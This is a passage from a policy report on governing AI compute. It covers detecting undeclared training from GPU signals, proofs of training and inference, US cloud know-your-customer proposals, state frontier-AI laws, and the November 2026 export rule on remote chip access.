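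*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, which is close to the fourth step above. The system learns what the chip's electric current looks like during declared work, then flags anything different. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

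The method depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the system flagged almost every idle moment as suspicious. That error is easy to notice, but with another incomplete set of recordings the system missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so an inspector would have to test it regularly with known training. An alarm shows only that work is undeclared, because the system responded as strongly to undeclared non-AI work as to training.

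Kimpson also tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings, which came from the same type of chip. One classifier mistook 2.4% of samples from the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's question for training, and the other mistook 100%. High accuracy in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in another, let alone in a commercial data centre.

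Customers may be able to disguise their workloads, but doing so reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements.

### False alarms

Large training runs are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 of a provider's 10,000 workloads are large training runs and that the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, both on those runs and on the other workloads. It will flag nearly all 5 large runs but also about 500 of the other 9,995 workloads, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be correct.

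| Workloads checked | Error rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5% | 4.8 | 500 | 1% |
| All 10,000 | As measured by Rahman and Tajdari | 4.9 | 306 | 1.6% |
| All 10,000 | 0.05% | 5.0 | 5 | 50% |
| The 50 largest | 5% | 4.8 | 2.3 | 68% |

Excluding small customers reduces false alarms far more than lowering the classifier's error rate from 5% to 3%. If the provider first uses billing records to select the 50 workloads large enough to matter, a 5% error rate produces two or three false alarms instead of 500. Heim and colleagues recommend such a filter. It works only if the threshold is high, because a scheme that also covered small biological models would again have to check thousands of workloads.

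The last row of the table is probably too optimistic, though. The 45 other large workloads include the biggest inference services and other jobs that most resemble a large training run, so the classifier may misclassify more than 5% of them.

Watching for longer can also reduce false alarms, since a large training run lasts weeks. Kimpson and colleagues combined their five-minute results over a whole day and got false alarms on 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large run. A provider can also make a classifier more cautious about flagging training, but it will then miss more training runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator searching for secret training would accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a cloud company would prefer not to bother legitimate customers.

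The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the provider does after an alarm. Calling a customer who spends millions of dollars a month is little trouble, and the provider probably has an account manager who can do it. Cutting off that customer by mistake could ruin a product launch. With the error rates measured so far, a classifier's result is a good enough reason to ask the customer about a workload, but not to cut off service.

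### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell from inference, because the developer trains the model partly by running it. The model's attempts at problems are inference, and they can take up most of the computing.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the developer, Reflection, used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days of pre-training (roughly 3.2 million chip-hours) and then about 10,500 chips for about four weeks of reinforcement learning (roughly 7.1 million chip-hours). During reinforcement learning, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran the model for each chip that updated the weights, so only about 1,600 to 2,100 chips were doing what a classifier would recognise as training. A classifier that examined each chip separately could correctly label at least 79% of the cluster as inference and still fail to detect that the whole cluster was training a model.

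The other signals become less reliable too. Beam's training ran its tasks in isolated test environments spread over more than 20 clusters, two cloud companies and four regions, so a provider could not expect the job to stay within one cluster.

Chip use can also be uneven during reinforcement learning. *RollPacker* (2025) measured a run on 32 Nvidia H800 chips and found that generating attempts took about 70% of each step. Chips that finished early stood idle until the longest attempts were done. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that generation took 49% to 58% of each step for a model with 32 billion parameters. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which sets AI agents the task of developing AI systems, pre-training kept four chips steadily busy, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts. These experiments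 were small, and Reflection's system reduced the waiting by generating attempts and updating weights at the same time, so a provider can't assume that every developer's reinforcement learning will follow this pattern.

A provider might recognise reinforcement learning by frequent, large data transfers from a small group of machines to a much larger one, as updated weights are copied across. Beam's inference machines regularly fetched new weights from its training machines, and a full copy of the model's 501 billion parameters at 16 bits each is about one terabyte. An ordinary chatbot service loads a model and leaves its weights unchanged until the next version. This method is untested, since none of the 2026 classification experiments covered reinforcement learning on anything like Beam's scale.

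A rule can make the provider's task easier by counting all the computing in a job. The EU's wording includes all computing meant to improve a model before its release, so a provider would not need to separate the attempts from the updates, though it would still have to recognize that both belong to the same job.

Lawmakers may also have to rely less on the distinction between training and inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing instruments for governing AI computing were designed for training. Ansari expects that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for rules as models gain more from extra computing after training and from later adaptation.

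### What a customer could prove

A customer could also offer the provider proof of what it ran. The most developed technology for this is confidential computing. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the provider cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do many data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

To run a check, the customer could load its data and a checking program into the protected area. The chip would calculate a digital fingerprint of the program and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The provider or a regulator would then compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has already inspected. If they match, it can trust the program's result without seeing the data.

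A developer might use this to prove that it ran a safety test and got a certain score, or that it did not train on a certain dataset. For example, it could have addressed the 2023 US order's special threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which providers could not check from their ordinary records. But the proof covers only what ran inside the protected area, so it does not rule out other work by the customer on other chips.

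The hardware is on sale, and developers can already run language models on it. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025), for example, measures how models adapted for chip design perform on it. Methods for using the hardware to prove facts to a regulator are less mature. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial operation, and that researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models.

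Proof-of-training methods instead check a record of the training itself. In the scheme from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer saves its training code, the order in which it used the data, and snapshots of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the verifier only hashes, short codes that commit it to these files without revealing them. The verifier can then have parts of the training repeated on computers that both sides trust, to check whether one snapshot leads to the next. The developer can't easily invent a history afterwards, because the files would have to match the hashes.

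*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents practical tests for such records. One test relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting data it has just seen, so a snapshot of the model can show whether the developer used a given piece of data at that point in training. The tests exposed every attack then known from earlier research on such proofs. However, the verifier has to see sensitive data, and Heim and colleagues note that a fully private version was left for future work.

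Zero-knowledge proofs could close that gap, because they let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *zkDL* (2023) presents such a proof for training. The proof took less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters, but Beam is about 50,000 times larger.

Proofs of inference could help a provider check a customer's claim that its chips are only answering questions. An auditor could repeat a sample of the work and compare the answers. Auditors have usually had to accept approximate matches because different chips round numbers slightly differently. However, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results exactly across several types of Nvidia GPU. The auditor still needs detailed information about the original calculation.

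*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a model's answer without repeating the whole calculation. The test follows a random path back through the network from the answer and checks that the numbers along the path are consistent. The weights stay secret, but the verifier must know the model's architecture, which many leading developers also keep secret.

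## What US rules would have made providers record and report

Outside export controls, US law does not require cloud providers to report what their customers are training, even when they recognise a large training run. In 2024 federal officials twice proposed reporting duties that would have covered cloud companies, and California's legislature passed a bill that would have made them keep records on their largest customers, but none of the three took effect.

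The texts differ in whether they would have required a provider to keep information, send it to the government or act on it. Officials usually ask for stored records only during an investigation, but they can learn from a provider's report about a training run they had no reason to look for.

| Text | Records on customers | Reports without being asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Identity, payments and log-ins of all foreign customers | A yearly certificate, and every large AI training run for a foreign customer | Never finished |
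| Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | None | Quarterly, on a company's own large clusters and training runs | Never finished |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Identity, purpose, payments and log-ins of very large customers | None | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | None | None from providers; developers report | Enacted |

### The orders of 2021 and 2023

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American provider and sell it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that resellers might not track who their customers are, so investigators may not get a customer's name even when they demand it.

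Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers and keep records on them. The rules would also let the department restrict customers involved in cyberattacks. *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), a note from the law firm Wiley, warned that this could extend banking-style checks to many technology companies. The order gave the department 180 days to propose the rules and placed no immediate requirements on companies, according to Steptoe's *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers*.

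The department took three years to propose the rules. It asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Commenters said that providers collected no standard set of information from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but some expected skilled hackers to get around them.

President Biden added AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order called for reports on large models, large clusters and foreign customers' training runs. It also required the department to propose that providers make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The department published one proposal on January 29, 2024, that combined the order's duties for cloud providers with the 2021 order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*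 (2024), compared the identity checks to know-your-customer rules in other industries.

### The January 2024 proposal

AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule would have applied to any "US person" offering infrastructure as a service, with no minimum size. Infrastructure as a service meant any computing resource on which customers could run software of their choice, including free trials. The Bureau of Industry and Security thought this also covered proxy services, which relay internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group, objected that the rule could cover almost any online service that lets users enter information.

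American resellers counted as providers, but the foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not. For example, the rule would not have covered an Irish subsidiary that ran its own service, though the subsidiary might have counted as a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's service.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. It would have had to find out whether an applicant and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that included American companies and anyone located in the United States. If they all were, the provider would have had no further duties for that account. A Delaware company with even one foreign beneficial owner would still have been subject to further checks.

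From foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider would have collected:

- name, address, email address and telephone number
- the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- for a company, the country under whose laws it was formed and the names of its beneficial owners
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

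The last item is a continuing log rather than a one-time form. The bureau left out national identification numbers because public comments persuaded it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome. Egan and Heim had wanted providers to collect an identity document number.

Before opening the account, the provider would have had to verify these details, using documents, other methods or both, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Each provider would have decided for itself when to refuse an unverified customer and when to allow limited use while it kept checking. This flexibility would have suited a small web host, but two providers could have treated the same doubtful customer differently. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

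An American provider would have been responsible for its foreign resellers' programmes as well as its own. It would have had to make each reseller run similar checks, and to hand over a reseller's written programme within ten days if the department asked for it. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Providers would have had to certify their programmes to the department every year. They would have reported how many customers they had, who their foreign resellers were, and how they detected cyberattacks and large training runs. They would also have reported how many foreign accounts they had not verified, and the date they would close each one if the checks kept failing. The department could have asked for an audit. The bureau expected to give companies about a year to comply after it published a final rule.

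The Secretary of Commerce could have exempted a provider from the identity checks and certificates if it ran a programme to deter abuse. The provider's staff would have looked for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or hijacked accounts, and responded to them. The Secretary would have decided on each application after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Sharing information with other providers and cooperating with police would have counted in an applicant's favour.

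This exemption did not cover reports on AI training, so an exempt provider might have had to report the owners and payment details of a foreign customer it had not been required to check.

**Reports on AI training.** A provider would have had to report any deal with or on behalf of a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The department would have set the technical test in separate rules. "Training" meant any process by which a model learns from data, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

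The duty applied once the provider had "knowledge" of the deal. Knowledge included being aware that such a deal was highly probable, and a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts. The proposal did not require any particular monitoring system or level of accuracy. A provider would have learned about most large training runs from the contract and the size of the order, since methods for recognising training from measurements were still experimental.

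The department gave examples of less obvious cases. An American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model. An American company training a model for a foreign client would have to report if the model turned out more capable than planned. That company, not the building's owner, would still have to report if its machines were in someone else's building.

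In each report, the provider would have had to give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have had to describe how the trained weights would be protected and list any security breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. A provider would have known little about a customer's past breaches unless it asked, and would have had few ways to check the answer.

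### One foreign customer

Suppose a company in São Paulo, owned equally by its two Brazilian founders, wants to rent 110,000 H100s from an American provider for 40 days. At 34% utilisation, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and the cluster is large enough to meet both default tests in the 2023 order. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $211 million.

| Date | What happens |
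|---|---|
| February | The provider collects the details of the company and both founders and verifies them, then opens the account |
| March 1 | The company signs a contract to train a model that meets the technical test |
| March 16 | The provider's report is due, 15 days after the deal |
| March 26 | The department asks for more information |
| April 1 | Training starts |
| April 10 | The provider's answers are due, 15 days after the request |
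| May 10 | Training ends |
| Two years after the account closes or was last used | The provider may delete its identity records |

If the provider noticed a mistake in its report, it would have 15 days to correct it.

If the company rented the chips through a Brazilian reseller, the reseller would check the founders and send its report to the American provider by March 16. The provider would have to pass it on within 30 days of the deal, by March 31. But if the reseller learned only on March 20 what the chips were for, it would have until April 4 to report, four days after the provider's deadline. The department would probably have had to fix this conflict in a final rule.

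The maximum civil penalty for failing to report was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For this contract, it would have been about $422 million. A wilful violation was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### What officials could do with a report

The São Paulo company would not have needed permission to train its model. The department wanted to know who was behind such runs, and it could have asked the provider for more information about any risk to national security and recommended precautions. The identity records had the more traditional purpose of helping police trace the person behind an account.

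Under the proposed text, the Secretary could use either of two "special measures" only with reasonable grounds to conclude that foreign persons were actually misusing American cloud services. The Secretary could restrict one customer only after finding a pattern of such conduct, and a whole country only after finding that a significant number of people there misused the services or sold them to others who did. Training a large model was not enough to justify either measure. The law firm WSGR described a lower threshold, writing that the department could block or restrict customers if it believed they might use cloud services for cyberattacks.

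Special measures would also have been slow, because a provider would not have had to carry one out until 180 days after the Secretary's decision. If the Secretary had decided against the São Paulo company on April 10, the provider could have waited until October 7, almost five months after the training ended. This delay makes the power nearly useless against a 40-day training run, though it is reasonable when the government cuts off a whole country and many honest businesses have to move.

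The department could also have reviewed the deal under its older powers over technology supply chains, which allow it to prohibit a transaction. But those powers target technology supplied by companies connected to foreign adversaries, so they are poorly suited to a deal between an American supplier and a Brazilian customer.

The reports would therefore have worked mainly as an early warning. Officials could have contacted the customer, alerted an intelligence agency, or checked whether sanctions or export controls applied. They would have had about two weeks between the report and the start of training, or longer if the customer signed well before the chips were ready.

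### What the 2025 repeal removed

President Trump repealed Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, but left his own 2021 order in place. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to undo anything that conflicted with his new AI policy. The repeal affected the parts of the cloud proposal differently:

| Part of the proposal | Basis | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
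| Identity checks on foreign customers, and records | Order 13984 | Basis remains |
| Exemptions | Order 13984 | Basis remains |
| Special measures | Order 13984 | Basis remains |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | Order 14110 | Specific instruction gone, though order 13984 also mentions customers who sublease |
| Reports on foreign AI training | Order 14110 | Instruction gone |

The department could in principle still finalize the identity-check requirement without a new order. The AI reporting requirement would be much harder to justify, because the 2021 order does not mention AI training.

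It shows little sign of trying to finish either part. At the end of 2024, the proposal was at the "final rule stage" of the department's regulatory agenda, the list of rules it plans to issue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The next agenda, labelled spring 2025, no longer listed the proposal among the bureau's proposed, final or completed rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That list leaves out long-term projects, so officials may have postponed the proposal rather than dropped it.

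The administration posted its 2026 regulatory agenda on July 3, according to the American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The cloud proposal is not among the bureau's three priorities in the accompanying Department of Commerce *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, which are a new framework for AI exports, copper tariffs, and easier exports of drones. It was also not among the four draft rules from the bureau that OIRA, the White House office that reviews such drafts, listed in *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) on July 19. It is also missing from ST&R's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a selection of the department's trade rules that includes long-term and withdrawn ones.

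Most likely, the department has left the proposal dormant, neither finishing nor formally withdrawing it. Recent agendas include an entry with a similar title, "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but that entry belongs to the programme on technology from foreign adversaries and is separate from the proposal to check foreign customers. When the government restricted foreign customers' access to AI chips in November 2026, it used export licences, according to Morrison Foerster.

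### Quarterly reports on models and clusters

The bureau turned the rest of Biden's reporting plan into a separate proposal in September 2024. American companies and individuals would have had to report every quarter if they were training a model above the 10^26 threshold or acquiring a cluster above the 10^20 threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau raised the network speed used to define a covered cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

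After a company reported, the bureau would have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered its training plans, its protection against theft, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. For the next seven quarters, the company would also have had to confirm whether it had anything new to report.

This proposal would have covered the large American developers that the January proposal left out. A cloud provider would have reported its own large clusters, and a developer renting one would have reported its training run. Officials could have compared the reports and asked questions if a very large new cluster appeared and nobody reported training on it. But they would have had to work out which developer was using which cluster, because providers would not have had to list their customers.

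The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. It wanted to know whether the defence industry could depend on advanced models, whether those models were safe and well protected, and whether the government needed to do more. The proposal gave officials no power to stop a training run. The penalties were smaller than those in the January proposal. Under the act, wilfully refusing to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, or both.

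Trump repealed the order behind this proposal but left the 1950 act in place. That may be why the bureau still listed the proposal at the final rule stage in the spring 2025 agenda. In 2026 the proposal was not among the department's stated priorities, and in July it was not among the rules under White House review.

### The cluster duties in California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers, but it also contained know-your-customer rules for companies that operate large computing clusters. The rules would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million.

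The operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing for, and then assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time a customer came back for that much computing. It would also have had to log IP addresses and access times, as in the federal proposal. But the bill did not distinguish between American and foreign customers, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have gone through the same checks as the São Paulo company.

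Operators would have kept their records for seven years and given them to the state's attorney general only on request. The attorney general would therefore have needed a reason to ask, but could have asked years after the training, for instance if the model had caused harm. Under the federal proposal, the provider might have deleted its records by then.

The bill also went further than either federal proposal on shutdowns. It would have required operators to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models, but it did not specify when they had to do so. Operators who broke the rules would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

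Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His veto message argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in risky settings. He did not object to the cluster duties specifically. His complaint about size applies to them too, since they used the same threshold, but it is a weaker argument against a cheap identity check.

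### State laws that cover only developers

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year after the veto. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

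SB 53 contains none of SB 1047's duties for operators of computing clusters. It mentions cloud computing only in a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A company such as Google has duties under the law for developing models but not for renting out chips.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows the same model for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

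California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information, so the state needed to make their reporting mandatory and standardised. The legislators gave no reason for leaving out cloud providers. One plausible reason is that they wanted test results and safety plans, which a provider doesn't have. The veto had also made a shorter bill with fewer opponents more attractive.

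SB 53 leaves out cloud providers, which makes it harder to find a developer that hides a training run. The law depends on companies to recognise that they have crossed the threshold, and a provider whose records show that a customer has crossed it without acknowledging it has no duty to tell anyone. The law's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees, but not engineers at the cloud company who notice that a supposedly small customer has kept 40,000 chips busy for three months.

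The Illinois audits could still use some of the providers' records. An auditor could test a developer's account of its training by asking for its cloud invoices and comparing the chip-hours with the models it has declared. But the audits cover only large frontier developers, so they would not reveal a company that had never identified itself as one.

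## Licences for remote access under US export controls

The US government finally completed a rule on rented AI chips by using export licences instead of requirements written for cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already decided which foreign companies could buy advanced American chips. In November 2026 it extended that system to overseas data centres where Chinese and certain other companies use the chips remotely. To do this, it had to work around its long-held view that renting out a computer is not an export.

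### Why renting a chip was not an export

The bureau's Export Administration Regulations control hardware, software and technical information. Someone exports these items by shipping them out of the United States, sending code abroad or letting people abroad download it. A customer in Shenzhen who rents a server in Virginia receives the results of calculations but none of these items.

The bureau took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion, concluding that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations. The bureau reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. It likewise did not treat a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, provided the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled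 technology.

The distinction makes sense in a law about goods that cross borders, but much less if the government wants to limit how much computing a foreign company can do, because the company can train the same model whether it rents or owns the hardware.

The gap became more important as the bureau tightened its chip controls from October 2022. In November 2023 it began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in a restricted country, even if the company took delivery elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which are listed in "Country Group D:5". The group had 22 members in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the bureau counts Hong Kong as part of China. A Chinese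 company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to receive H100 chips, but it did not need one to rent access to them from a Malaysian firm.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for shipments that the government considered safe. The rule also extended export controls to the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

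The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with the restricted countries in the third. Countries in the middle tier, such as Malaysia, each had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota if its government made commitments to Washington, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The quota applied to chips sent to a country, regardless of who later used them. It might have made rented chips in Malaysia scarcer and more expensive, but it was an imprecise way to limit a Chinese customer's access to them.

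Chip companies and allied governments protested against the rule. In May 2025, under President Trump, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, and companies had little idea what would follow. The bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

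### Two measures in the first half of 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's default was to refuse licences to export advanced chips to China and Macau. It then began reviewing applications case by case for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

Under the new policy, an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment of chips before it leaves the country. The text in the Federal Register also requires the company receiving the chips to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must submit a list of certain remote users.

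These conditions address the risk of remote access only for chips that somebody wants to ship to China. They are also hard to enforce, because the recipient has to turn away paying customers in its own country to comply with a foreign law, and American inspectors can't easily check on site whether it does.

The second measure clarified the status of a licence requirement from November 2023, which the Diffusion Rule had moved to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country still needed a licence to receive the chips, wherever the company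 was located. BIS had suspended only certain new requirements in the Diffusion Rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) points out.

Under the guidance, genuine operators that otherwise followed the regulations could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance covered only who could receive chips, so a Malaysian firm could still rent them out.

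### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress had meanwhile tried to regulate renting directly. The Remote Access Security Act would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls, to let officials regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their shipment. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

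The change came from the administration rather than Congress, where only one chamber had passed a bill. In August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported on the preparations. By early November the Commerce Department was finalising the text, according to two people cited in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the department relied on the 2018 act to issue the rule without first asking for comments.

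The bill would have let officials require a licence for remote access itself, whereas the rule requires one for the chips. Much of the rule's complexity comes from that choice.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security made the 132-page document public. It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comment period ends, in this case on January 19, 2027. The bureau says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who had never seen the bureau issue a rule that it had not written. This could cause practical trouble, because companies will take their questions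 about the rule to an agency whose staff did not write it.

The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote, the new term replaces the old one because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an advanced AI chip, and the rule does not depend on whether anyone has built a superintelligent system.

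The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a licence to export a covered chip from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The licence is needed if the company making the transaction has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The rule depends on the customer's home country and covers data centres in any foreign country, although Johnson describes it as restricting shipments to data centres in embargoed countries.

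"Knowledge" is as broad here as in the 2024 cloud proposal, so a strong suspicion can be enough. For example, a server manufacturer in Taiwan needs a licence to sell 2,000 H100s to an operator whose business plan names a Chinese company as the tenant for half of them. If the operator truly has no such tenant when it buys the chips but signs one a year later, the manufacturer has done nothing wrong, and the duty falls on the operator.

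The duty to get a licence falls on the operator because the rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre starts providing significant computing to a restricted company after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence, even if nobody moves or sells the chips. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export, such as one that bought its machines second-hand.

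American jurisdiction over a Malaysian data centre depends on the chips inside it. The bureau's regulations cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and the November rule keeps that principle. A *de minimis* allowance often lets exporters ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product. It doesn't apply here if they know of the prohibited use, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't exempt them. The rule covers the chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

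### Significant, direct and indirect access

Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres. A digital link can be enough, so two buildings that run as a single system can be counted together however far apart they are. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from the rest.

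A licence is still needed when access is indirect, as when a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 H100s and gives a Beijing company access to them. The wording "to or for" a company also appears to cover work done on the company's behalf. If a contractor in Jakarta trained a model for a Chinese client, the computing would be "for" the client even if the client never logged in to the machines. To comply, an operator needs to know what its customers do for other people.

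The operator also needs to know who owns its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in restricted countries. That inquiry is broader than the test for a licence. If a Chinese investor holds 20% of a Thai software company that has its headquarters in Bangkok and no parent, the operator should find out about the investor, but the stake alone does not give the company a headquarters or a parent in China. The operator would want to see the shareholders' agreement before deciding whether the stake gives the investor control.

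The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" is easiest to apply to a customer that runs nothing else. A Chinese video company might use 2,000 chips to recommend clips to its viewers and later use the same chips to train a language model. The cloud operator would then need a licence, even though the customer, the contract and the number of chips had not changed. The operator can ask the customer to declare its use and make it promise to report changes, but the workload classification methods described earlier were not designed to tell a recommender system from a language model in a commercial cloud.

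### Services that were already running

Operators that were already providing significant computing to restricted companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so whether they can continue depends partly on how quickly officials process applications. The bureau will review applications case by case, with no stated presumption of approval or refusal.

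The consequence of missing the deadline is oddly vague. An operator without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which reads more like a threat to block its next order of chips than a penalty for the service itself. This is still a serious threat to a data centre company, because its hardware goes out of date within a few years and customers will leave if it can't buy the next generation.

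Applying also carries a risk, because an operator has to describe its service to officials who may not agree that it was lawful in the past, even if the operator relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions and believed that it plainly was. Morrison Foerster criticises the rule for making "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that restricted companies used remotely.

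A separate provision protects some chips that were already in transit. Qualifying shipments can finish their journey by December 21, 2026.

### A Malaysian data centre outgrows the threshold

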